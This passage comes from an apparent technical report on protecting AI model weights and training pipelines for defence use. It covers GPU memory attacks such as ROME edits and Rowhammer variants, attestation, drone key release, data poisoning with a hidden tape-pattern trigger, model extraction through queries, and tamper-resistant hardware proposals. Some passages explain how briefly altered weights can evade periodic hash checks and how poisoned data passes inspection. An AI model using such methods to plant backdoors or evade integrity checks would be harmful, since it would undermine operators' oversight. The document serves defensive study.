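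In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) ran a ROME attack in the laboratory of Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. A malicious Python module rewrote the weights in GPU memory, and Stealthium's sensor detected it by tracing each GPU task back to the Python code that submitted it. An attacker who writes to memory from a DPU might not submit any such task, so a monitor would have to detect the change in the weights themselves. Stealthium is still researching how to do this.

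### Which checks would have caught the attack

The results below are inferences from what each check covers, for an attack that changes weights in memory from a compromised DPU.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature on the model file | Misses it, because the file on disk has not changed |
| GPU attestation | Misses it, because the GPU's firmware and settings have not changed |
| DPU attestation, or comparing DPU firmware with a known-good copy | Catches it only if the attacker altered the DPU's firmware |
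| Limits on which memory each device can access | Block it if the limits are on and exclude the model's memory |
| Confidential computing on the CPU and GPU | Should block it, by closing the protected memory to other devices |
| Hashing the weights in memory again | Catches it at the next check, if the weights are still altered |

An attacker who logs in to a DPU with a stolen administrator password can leave the firmware untouched. Products like Eclypsium's, which compare firmware with known-good copies, would then detect no changes.

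The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits devices' access to memory. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* assigns it to the platform, along with memory encryption and device attestation. However, the IOMMU is off by default in the server's start-up settings, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). An owner relying on NVIDIA's reassurance therefore has to check that setting.

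### Rowhammer: changing memory without writing to it

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows over and over, which can make cells in neighboring rows lose enough charge to change their values. The attacker never writes to the victim's part of the memory but does need to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Eclypsium's *ai data center security* points out that customers frequently share AI hardware, which gives an attacker that opportunity.

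In 2025, University of Toronto researchers cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit with their GPUHammer attack, Osborne reports. The classifier had 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing.

A single bit can matter this much because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

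value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign is 0, the exponent is 14 (01110 in binary) and the fraction is 0.

| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Last bit of the fraction | 0 01110 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |
| Sign | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| First bit of the exponent | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

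Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs, so a weight of 32,768 can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The damage depends on the number format. Another 16-bit format common in AI, bfloat16, has an eight-bit exponent, so the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In one common 8-bit format, the flip turns 0.5 into only 128.

The model file on disk still contains 0.5, so its hash is unchanged and the maker's signature is still valid. Reloading the file would repair the weight, but the operator would first have to suspect a problem.

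### From one flipped bit to the whole server

In April 2026, three new attacks went further than ruining a model and targeted the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. If a flipped bit redirects a page-table entry to memory the attacker controls, the attacker can write further entries and gain access to the rest of the GPU's memory. Page tables can also point to the CPU's memory, which gives the attacker a way to reach the whole server.

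| Attack | NVIDIA cards | Result | Does turning on the IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Read and write access to all of the CPU's memory | Yes |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 (1,171 flips) and RTX A6000 (202 flips) | Full administrator control of the server, shown on the RTX 3060 | Yes |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Full administrator control of the server | No |

GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page tables, and GeForge corrupts the directory that points to it. GPUBreach matters most for defence because switching on the IOMMU, otherwise an easy fix, does not stop it.

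These attacks also threaten secrecy, because an attacker who uses Rowhammer to gain full access to GPU memory can copy unencrypted weights. The attacker can also change the weights, for example with a selective ROME edit, instead of relying on a random bit flip to have a useful effect.

These demonstrations used a gaming card, the RTX 3060, and a workstation card, the RTX A6000, both with GDDR6 memory. The largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100, H100 and B200, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a different design that stacks memory chips beside the processor. The Toronto team tried GPUHammer on an A100 and saw no bit flips, which is encouraging, but a different hammering pattern might still work on these GPUs. None of the April demonstrations involved an H100 or B200. Some data-centre cards, including NVIDIA's A40, also use GDDR6, so a buyer should ask which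 memory a card has rather than rely on its product category. A forward base or vehicle is more likely than a large data centre to run its models on a workstation card.

### What the remedies cost

Error-correcting memory (ECC), the usual defence against Rowhammer, stores extra bits with each block of data. A typical scheme can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but with three or more it may miss the error or "correct" the wrong bit. Osborne writes that no software patch can fix the flaw that GPUHammer exposed, but A6000 owners can turn on ECC, which corrects single flips. The Toronto team found that this slowed AI workloads by up to 10% and used 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes.

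Error correction is worth its overhead, but it no longer gives full protection. GPUThor, a later attack from the University of Toronto, defeated it on some workstation cards. Owners can still protect those cards by not sharing them. If a GPU runs only one organisation's approved programs, an outsider can't run code on it to hammer its memory. The drawback is that the card sits idle whenever its owner doesn't need it.

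Repeating the attestation takes little computing time. If a verifier requests new measurements every hour, it will detect altered firmware an average of half an hour after the change. But if a GPU has to reset before measuring itself again, it loses the contents of its memory, and the model is unavailable until the server reloads it. Hourly attestation also does not protect the model's weights.

Attestation can cover more of the server. In one of its multi-GPU modes, NVIDIA measures both the eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs can also prove their identity and report their firmware under SPDM, according to *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026). A defence buyer could withhold a model's key until the DPU and BMC also pass.

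Each added component has its own certificate chain, reference values and revocation checks, so a classified network has more files to import and keep current. Eclypsium offers to do part of this work. Its sales document, *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), advertises a database of 15 million known-good firmware images and checks that use no GPU time. The claim about GPU time is plausible mainly because the product checks firmware, not the far larger set of weights in GPU memory.

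NVIDIA has built software that runs on the DPU and looks for threats while the server is running. Its separation from the server's operating system is useful if malware has taken over the host, but doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the DPU, as in Eclypsium's scenario.

Hashing the weights in memory is the most direct remedy, since weights normally stay fixed while a model answers questions. A B200 can read its memory at about 8 terabytes a second, so reading 100 gigabytes of weights takes at least 12.5 milliseconds. If hashing took 50 times as long, one check a minute would use about 1% of the GPU's time. On these rough estimates, a defence agency could probably run frequent checks without using much GPU time.

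An attacker may be able to avoid periodic checks. If the server hashes its weights at a random moment in each minute, an attacker who alters them for ten seconds to distort one answer and then restores them has about a one-in-six chance of being caught. The check also misses changes to the model's working data, which have no reference value because they change with every word the model produces.

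The program that computes the hash needs protection too, because an attacker who controls the server can make it return the expected value. It should run inside a TEE, and a verifier on another machine should choose when to check and send a nonce to include in the hash. These measures don't stop the physical attacks on the TEE.

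## A defence AI pipeline from sensor to fielded model

A drone's computer can hash its AI model and confirm that nobody has altered the weights since an engineer approved them. The hash doesn't show whether the model should have been approved, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model if the drone is lost. Suppose a reconnaissance drone uses an image classifier to sort what its camera sees into tanks, trucks and everything else. The classifier's development starts with thousands of photographs, and many people handle the data and the model before the drone flies with it.

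The arrangement below is illustrative. It combines mechanisms that exist separately.

| Stage | What a chip signs | Who verifies it | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The camera's security chip signs each image's hash, time and position | The server that receives the images | The scene, which may contain decoys |
| Labelling | The chip in each labeller's identity card signs that person's labels | The server that assembles the training set | Mistakes and deliberately false labels |
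| Training | The training server's processor signs hashes of the data, settings and finished model | The officer who approves models | Flaws in the data, and physical attacks on the server |
| Transfer | A key-storage module signs the approved model file | The gateway to the classified network | Malicious code that was in the file before approval |
| Deployment | The drone's processor signs an attestation | The key server | Decrypted weights in the drone's memory |
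| Update | The key-storage module signs the new model and its version number | The drone | Drones that miss the update |

### Signed images and labels

The camera's signature shows which camera produced an image and that nobody changed the file afterwards. The chip will still sign a photograph of a decoy, such as an inflatable tank. Someone with access to the drone could also feed false pixels into the wire between the image sensor and the security chip, so the two should share a package or authenticate each other.

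NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with two other US agencies and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signing the original data, having anyone who later changes the data sign the change, and keeping the history in a signed, append-only record. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures. A signature made with ML-DSA-87, a quantum-resistant scheme, adds about 0.1% to the size of a five-megabyte photograph.

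The main benefit of signing labels is that engineers can trace and withdraw bad data. If a labeller marks a tank as a truck, the signature is still valid, but once someone notices the error, engineers can use the record to identify the labeller and find every model trained on that person's work.

The training server should check the data again just before using them. If the database's certificate fails that check, the NSA and its partners advise aborting the training run and auditing the whole database.

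### Proof of what went into a model

An ordinary attestation identifies a server's firmware but not the data it used for training. Property attestation adds a signed statement about how someone produced a model or dataset. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a system for large language models, using an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For the drone's classifier, it would work like this:

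1. The model's owner asks the server to train a classifier and sends a fresh challenge.
2. Software in a protected virtual machine loads the photographs, the model design and the training settings, and hashes them.
3. The server trains the classifier, hashes the result and obtains an attestation from the GPU.
4. Intel's attestation software signs a report that covers the request, the challenge, all the hashes and the measurement of the virtual machine.
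5. The approving officer compares the report with reference values, including the hash of the approved dataset.

The officer doesn't need to see the photographs or the weights, which may be more highly classified than the approval process. Reports can also form a chain, in which one shows that a model came from a particular dataset and another shows that the same model produced a particular answer.

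Large datasets complicate the hashing. They may not fit in protected memory, so the server reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order, and an attacker could swap a record after the server has hashed the disk. The researchers therefore hash each record as the training program reads it, and multiply the hashes together:

dataset hash = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … (mod q)

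Here q is a prime number, 2,048 bits long in the real system, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by q. Suppose q is 101 and three records hash to 5, 7 and 11. The product is 385 and the remainder is 82, whatever the order. If an attacker replaces the third record with one that hashes to 12, the remainder becomes 16. Each hash includes the record's position, so returning record 1 when the program requests record 2 also changes the result.

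The cost depends on how much other work the server does for each record.

| Task | Time without property attestation | Time with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| The same training, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
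| Testing that model on multiple-choice questions, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 13% |
| Preparing a dataset, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| A 50-question chat session with the 8-billion-parameter model | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| The single-question test with the same model | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but they divide the extra time by the longer total. By that measure, the single-question test has an overhead of 66%, although it takes three times as long. The chat session's overhead slightly exceeds 11% even by their measure.

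Most of the time needed for a single question goes to hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds. At that speed, hashing a 100-megabyte image classifier would take about a fifth of a second. The team tested only language models but says the method can be adapted to other kinds. The method's predecessor, Laminator, handled classifiers but ran entirely inside an Intel SGX enclave on the processor, without a GPU.

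The researchers also used the proof tool Tamarin to verify that an attacker who controls the server's software can't forge a report. They exclude physical attacks, including memory probes and swapped GPUs. This exclusion is serious because TEE.fail, a physical attack, extracted the key behind Intel's TDX reports. An attacker with such a key could falsely certify that a poisoned model was trained on the approved photographs. Property attestation is therefore useful in a guarded data centre but offers little protection against a contractor who can open the server.

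### Crossing to the classified network

Engineers might train the classifier on one network and prepare the drones on another, more highly classified one. After approval, a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores signing keys) signs the model file. Someone then carries the file to the second network on a disk or sends it through a one-way link, and a gateway there checks the signature.

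A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open, because some common formats for saving models can contain code that runs when the file loads. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, an Australian-led guide that New Zealand's NCSC co-signed with the NSA and five others, recommends formats that hold only weights. It also warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware in the weights themselves, which antivirus software may not scan.

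Engineers should convert the model to a weights-only format and scan it before the module signs it, because any later conversion would break the signature. The gateway should also quarantine and test the file. NCSC-NZ points out that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, and the same applies to models, so a model altered before publication would still have a valid signature.

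The gateway also needs up-to-date lists of revoked certificates, which are as hard to bring onto an isolated network as NVIDIA's.

### Releasing the key to the drone

The weights are encrypted in transit, so a technician can carry them to the airfield on an ordinary disk. A key server sends the decryption key separately, and only to a drone that passes attestation.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a random AES key, K. The hardware security module signs the encrypted file and a manifest, which lists the hash of the weights, the version number and the types of drone that may run the model.
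2. A technician copies the file to the drone and connects the drone to the key server by cable or radio.
3. The server sends a nonce.
4. The drone's TEE creates a new key pair for this session. The processor signs an attestation that contains the nonce, the firmware measurements and a hash of the new public key.
5. The server checks the signature, the certificate chain and the measurements. It then applies its own rules: whether anyone has reported the drone missing, whether it is due to fly today and whether it may run this version.
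6. If everything passes, the server encrypts K with the drone's new public key, sends the result and records the release.
7. The TEE recovers K and decrypts the weights. It runs the model only if the manifest's signature, hash and version are all correct.

A thief who copies the disk and records the exchange gets only encrypted weights and an encrypted key.

The key server's own rules matter most after a capture, because a stolen drone, like a server captured at a forward base, can pass every cryptographic check. The key server can then withhold the key only by checking the missing-drone report or the flight list.

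The server can refuse later requests, but it can't take back a key it has already released. Anyone who extracts that key can decrypt every copy of the file it encrypts, including copies made long before.

The drone's TEE must also cover the chip that runs the classifier. Many drones have a separate AI accelerator, and if the TEE protects only the main processor, the decrypted weights leave protected memory when the accelerator loads them.

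The key server is also an attractive target, because an administrator who can edit the flight list can give the model to any genuine drone. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) suggests dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a change.

### Flying without a radio link

Over enemy territory, the drone may have no connection to the server. The enemy may be jamming the connection, or the drone may stay silent to avoid detection. The drone must then carry everything it needs to decrypt the model.

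| Arrangement | What the enemy gains from capture | When it fails its own side |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stores the key permanently | Potentially the model, from any flying or parked drone, with unlimited time to attack the chip | Rarely, mainly when a firmware change stops the chip from unlocking the key |
| The server releases the key before each mission, and the drone keeps it only in memory that needs power | Potentially the model if the drone still has power, and probably nothing if it doesn't | After a power interruption in flight, or when the base's key server is down |
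| The same, but the drone erases the key and weights after tampering or a timeout | The model only if the enemy defeats the sensors and the timer | Also after a false alarm or an unexpectedly long flight |

Storing the key permanently on the device is the most reliable arrangement, but it also has the worst consequences if the device is lost. The chip can keep the key locked when the firmware is unapproved, but the attacks on FPGAs show that a laboratory may be able to read secrets without going through the firmware.

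Releasing the key for each mission protects drones in storage and drones that lose power in a crash. It does much less for a drone that the enemy brings down intact with its battery connected, because the decrypted weights are still in working memory. The drone must then erase both the weights and the key.

A timer limits how long the enemy has. Suppose flight times are normally distributed, with a mean of four hours and a standard deviation of half an hour, and the enemy captures a drone three hours after take-off.

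| Timer | Friendly flights that outlast it | Time left to the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | 16% | 1.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 2.3% | 2 hours |
| 6 hours | About 1 in 32,000 | 3 hours |

A six-hour timer almost never fails a friendly crew and is far shorter than the days the published optical attacks took, but it depends on a working clock. The Chypnosis attack stopped a chip's clock while its memory kept its contents. An enemy who could do the same within three hours could then take as long as they needed to extract the weights. They would need the right equipment near the crash site and detailed knowledge of the circuit board, which would be much easier to gain after capturing several drones.

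Tamper sensors have a similar weakness over a whole campaign. Suppose automatic erasure works in 95% of captures. If the enemy captures ten drones, the chance of recovering the model from at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One intact copy is enough, because all the drones carry the same weights. If the sensors also raise a false alarm once in every 500 flights, the owner loses the classifier on those flights even though no one has tampered with the drone.

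The importance of those losses depends on what else the drone can do. A reconnaissance drone that has erased its classifier can still fly home with its photographs if its flight controls don't depend on the same key. Its designers can therefore use per-mission keys, a timer and sensitive tamper sensors. A weapon that needs its model to find a target must fail less often, so its designers would have to choose a longer timer or less sensitive sensors and accept a greater risk of theft.

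### What captured equipment has given away

Armed forces have lost sensitive electronics in good condition. In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The crew destroyed only some of the equipment and documents on board. A drone has no crew, so its data has to be erased automatically.

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. Iranian officials said they had extracted its data, and in 2014 they showed what they described as a copy of the aircraft. The copy is evidence that the airframe's shape was useful to them, but not that they broke any encryption.

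More recent captures include computers designed for AI. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, used an NVIDIA Jetson Orin. The Orin is a commercial module for running AI models in robots and other small machines.

There is no well-documented public case of anyone extracting a working AI model from captured military equipment. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army that had copied an enemy's model would want to keep the theft secret so that the enemy kept using it.

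The enemy may not need the weights. If a captured drone still runs its classifier, engineers can put painted or covered vehicles in front of the camera until it classifies a tank as a truck. They could also record thousands of its outputs and use them to train an imitation. The Pentagon's guide lists physical access, evasion and the training of a substitute model among the threats to AI systems in use. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent these attacks while the classifier is running, but using a timer to shut it down does.

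### Updating the fleet

New photographs from each mission can improve the next version of the classifier. When a drone receives that version, it checks the manifest's signature and compares the version number with its security chip's counter, which can only increase. Without the counter, an attacker could reinstall an old model with a known weakness, because the old signature remains valid.

An update can't reach a drone that is away or out of contact, so some drones will fly with the old model. The key server can withhold the old key when they next connect, but a drone that stores its key permanently doesn't need to get it from the server.

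Mission photographs also give the enemy a way into the training data. A captured drone's camera still has its signing key, so if the enemy uses the camera to photograph decoys and gets the images to the collection server, they will have valid signatures. The server should reject everything the drone sends after its loss, whatever the timestamps, because the enemy may control the clock.

The NSA and its partners advise repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. Under the Pentagon's guide, adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require reauthorising the whole system. Staff must still assess the model, and the official responsible for the system can require reauthorisation.

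### Poisoned data with valid signatures

The military may have too few photographs of its own to train a classifier from scratch, so its engineers might start with public images or with a model that someone else trained on them. Some public datasets contain only the web addresses of images, not the images themselves. When a website's domain registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and replace the images. The NSA and its partners cite 2023 research that put the cost of buying enough domains for effective poisoning at about $1,000 for many datasets, and as little as $60 for one.

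The agencies propose that the dataset's curator publish a hash of each image, which users check when they download it. This works only if the image was clean when the curator hashed it, because an image that an attacker altered earlier will still match its hash. Data gathered directly from the web has no original to hash, so the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites.

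Poisoning can be hard to detect in the finished model. Suppose an attacker slips 200 photographs into a training set of 100,000. Each shows a tank with a particular pattern of tape on its turret and carries the label "truck". The classifier may learn to label any tank with that tape a truck while still recognising every other tank. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because no test image includes the tape. Inspectors who check 500 training images at random have a 37% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones, and may take any they do see for labelling mistakes.

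Every signature in the pipeline could be valid in this case, because the error would be in the approval. The server could still prove that it trained the classifier on the approved dataset, and the drone could still prove that it was running the approved classifier.

It is less clear how often such attacks happen. NCSC-NZ cites "joint reporting on AI data security" as confirmation that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That reporting is most likely the NSA's 2025 sheet, which describes methods and costs but no confirmed attack by an adversary.

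A model can also go wrong without an attacker. A classifier trained on summer photographs may fail when snow covers the ground. The NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes in performance usually indicate this kind of drift, while abrupt changes usually indicate an attack. That is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker could poison each update slightly to make the damage look like drift.

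The best checks come from outside the signed pipeline. Engineers can test the classifier on photographs that a separate team took and kept offline. They can also train several models on different data and investigate when the models disagree, as both sets of agencies recommend. NCSC-NZ concedes training several models may cost too much for lower-risk systems, but a military targeting aid is not a lower-risk system.

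### Requirements and advice

Little of this pipeline is compulsory. The 2025 data sheet and the 2026 supply-chain guide, which the NSA dates to 13 March, are advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review the data sheet. Allied agencies co-signed both documents, so they are also guidance for several American allies.

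The Pentagon's guide mixes advice with existing rules. Each organisation chooses which of the guide's listed controls to use, but every Pentagon system, including a weapon or drone with AI, must be officially authorised before it operates. A model doesn't need its own authorisation, but the records for the system that runs it must include a security assessment of the model.

The guide also calls for an intelligence assessment of whether an AI system gives American forces a technical advantage. If it does, the system should receive stronger physical protection under the Pentagon's anti-tamper directive. When a system is retired, staff must account for its model weights as well as its hardware.

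Congress has gone further in an act that became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must address model tampering, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. The Pentagon also had to send Congress a report on its AI security practices by 31 August. Neither document appears to be public.

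Section 1513 matters more to contractors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), it requires a security framework that explicitly covers model weights and training data, and the risks of theft, tampering, poisoned data and counterfeit parts. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its contract rules. The most capable AI systems are to get protection similar to that of national security systems. However, the section sets no deadline for the framework, and it requires the Pentagon to weigh security against slower AI development. Neither section mentions attestation or specifies how a contractor should protect a decryption key.

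The new framework is supposed to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' cyber defences. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase on 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. For now contractors assess themselves, and the Pentagon was still studying industry's proposals for reform in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

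More rules may follow. The 2026 act also orders a framework for assessing AI models, including their security, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence bill. An earlier draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, which could help establish how often adversaries poison military data or steal models.

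## Proposals for tamper-resistant AI hardware

Confidential computing still leaves a model's weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where anyone who can probe the hardware could read them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that GPUs read the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting the memory would slow each read too much.

Two proposals would change the hardware itself. A secure weight module would seal the model and all its computation inside a tamper-resistant device. Authorisation circuits would prevent an AI chip from working without a signed licence.

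### The secure weight module

The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al.) lists the secure weight module eighth among its ten most important priorities. The module would store a model's weights and do all the computation on them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. A user could send in a prompt and get back an answer, but the hardware would permit little else.

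A TEE protects part of a general-purpose processor, which also runs an operating system, drivers and other people's programs. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have none of that software. Its circuits would also be simple enough that engineers might prove some of their security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

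| Part of the design | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| Memory and processor inside the same boundary | Probes on the wires between them, as in TEE.fail |
| Only the instructions needed to run a model | Malicious programs that copy the weights |
| A write-once store for weights, with fixed paths to the working memory | Weights that leak into the output |
| A separate circuit that checks every operation | Faults or attacks that make the chip do something else |
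| Attestation before the owner loads the weights | Counterfeit or altered modules |
| A minimal interface | Attackers who reconstruct the model from its answers |

The write-once store would be hard to build for a large model. Gekker and colleagues place it in on-chip memory, but the main on-chip cache of an H100 holds only 50 megabytes. A model with 100 gigabytes of weights would fill 2,000 such caches, so the boundary would also have to enclose separate memory chips.

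### What hardware security modules already do

Banks and certificate authorities have similarly protected their keys for decades with hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM generates a private key internally and never releases it. An application sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature. An attacker who takes over the application can request signatures while that access lasts, but cannot extract the key.

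This works because a properly made signature reveals nothing useful about the key. A model's answers offer no such assurance. Take a toy model with two secret weights:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input (1, 0) returns w₁ and the input (0, 1) returns w₂, so two queries reveal the whole model, even if it runs on strongly tamper-resistant hardware. Real models have billions of weights and far more complicated formulas. For its 2024 report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND asked experts whether attackers could recover a model this way, and their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have already recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access.

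Gekker and colleagues suggest that a module could reveal less by returning only the most likely words instead of a probability for every word, withholding the model's written reasoning, or adding a little random noise. They also suggest monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. But an attacker can also use the answers to train an imitation, which Gekker and colleagues regard as an open problem for many uses. A drone's classifier is easier to restrict than a chatbot because it can return a single label, such as "tank".

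The size of the weights helps protect them against some attacks. RAND reports that many experts think power consumption or radio emissions leak data too slowly to reveal a whole model. At an assumed one kilobyte a second, extracting 100 gigabytes would take more than three years. Extracting a 32-byte AES key would take about 0.03 seconds, so the module would have to protect its keys at least as well as a hardware security module (HSM) does.

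### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government certifies HSMs and other cryptographic devices under the FIPS 140-3 standard. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarises the standard's four levels of physical security, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the device's inner workings |
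| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected secrets when someone tampers with a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

Level 3 devices must also either protect themselves against abnormal conditions, such as extreme temperatures or voltages, or pass tests that show they stay secure. Level 4 devices must have the protection built in. Low temperatures and sudden voltage drops defeated the sensors on FPGAs.

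Designers can extend the wire mesh used on secure chips to cover the whole enclosure and monitor the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance to detect a break-in anywhere. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that outsiders can't easily estimate. Gekker and colleagues add that FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly designed with such attackers in mind, so a Level 4 certificate is only a starting point for a weight module.

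### Why an accelerator is harder to enclose

The figures below compare an HSM on a plug-in card with a B200-class GPU running a model that uses all 100 gigabytes of its weights for every token.

| | HSM | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data | 32–48 bytes per key | 100 gigabytes |
| Power | Tens of watts | Up to 1,200 watts |
| Data needed for one job | A 48-byte hash | 100 gigabytes of weights for one token |

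Nearly all the power an AI chip uses becomes heat, which has to cross the security boundary. Designers could put the tamper-detecting layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. They could instead enclose the cooler too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest using metal foam to block the straight path through an air vent, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

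High bandwidth makes it difficult to leave the memory outside the boundary and encrypt it. At its full memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, a B200 would have to decrypt 500 billion 16-byte AES blocks every second. This is easier on smaller chips. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for edge devices that decrypts weights on their way into the chip at close to the memory's full speed. However, the design doesn't check whether the encrypted weights have been altered, so an attacker who can write to the memory could corrupt the model undetected.

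A sealed box is also hard to repair. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 2.5% chance of getting through the year without a failure. If the rack needed only 64 working GPUs, it would have about a 99% chance of still having enough at the end of the year, but the owner would have bought eight spares. Smaller enclosures waste less when a part fails, but designers have to fit them more closely to each GPU model.

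*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that false alarms multiply with the number of tamper-detecting enclosures. If each enclosure raised one false alarm in ten years, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have nearly three a day. A false alarm that only erases keys would interrupt the work, but some proposed enclosures would permanently disable the chip, so each false alarm would also destroy an expensive GPU.

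Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. No one has built an enclosure for a large accelerator that would show which of these figures is achievable.

### Chips that need a licence to run

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small authorisation circuits into every AI chip. Each would control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

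1. When the chip powers on, each circuit has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its function.
2. The circuit generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the circuit increases its allowance.
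5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops.

This reverses the usual roles in attestation, because the chip verifies the authoriser's identity. The chip needs no secret key of its own to do this.

Petrie aims to stop people from using stolen or diverted chips to develop dangerous AI. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, so the chip stops working unless someone renews its permission. The circuits don't hide anything stored on the chip, so someone who captured a drone could still copy the model's weights even after the drone lost the ability to run the model.

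The security assumptions also differ from a weapon designer's. The main adversary is a well-funded private group, perhaps with a secret $1 billion project, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips unnoticed. Resisting a state that openly attacks the hardware is a more ambitious goal. Stopping the private group would be valuable for export controls, but an enemy needs only one captured chip to copy a model. The design also assumes that the authoriser keeps its private key secret, the factory builds the circuits faithfully and the signature scheme remains secure for the life of the chip. Petrie recommends using several schemes, including quantum-resistant ones.

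The circuits would take up little space. Petrie estimates from published component sizes that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie reports no working chip. Engineers would have to fit the circuits around a chip's other logic without slowing it down, and show that a faulty circuit wouldn't stop legitimate work.

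On classified networks, the outgoing nonces could also be used to leak secrets, because random numbers look the same as encrypted data and a guard at the network's edge could not distinguish them. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that isolated data centres may object to sending them. With 16-byte nonces, that figure fits a chip with several hundred circuits. A chip with 10,000 circuits would send 160 kilobytes, and 100,000 such chips would send 16 gigabytes for each round of licences.

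The allowance would return to zero whenever the chip lost power, so a vehicle that restarted out of radio contact could not use its AI chip, even if its last licence was not yet due to expire. Like a server that releases mission keys, the authoriser could also disable friendly equipment by mistake.

### Sealed boxes or guarded buildings

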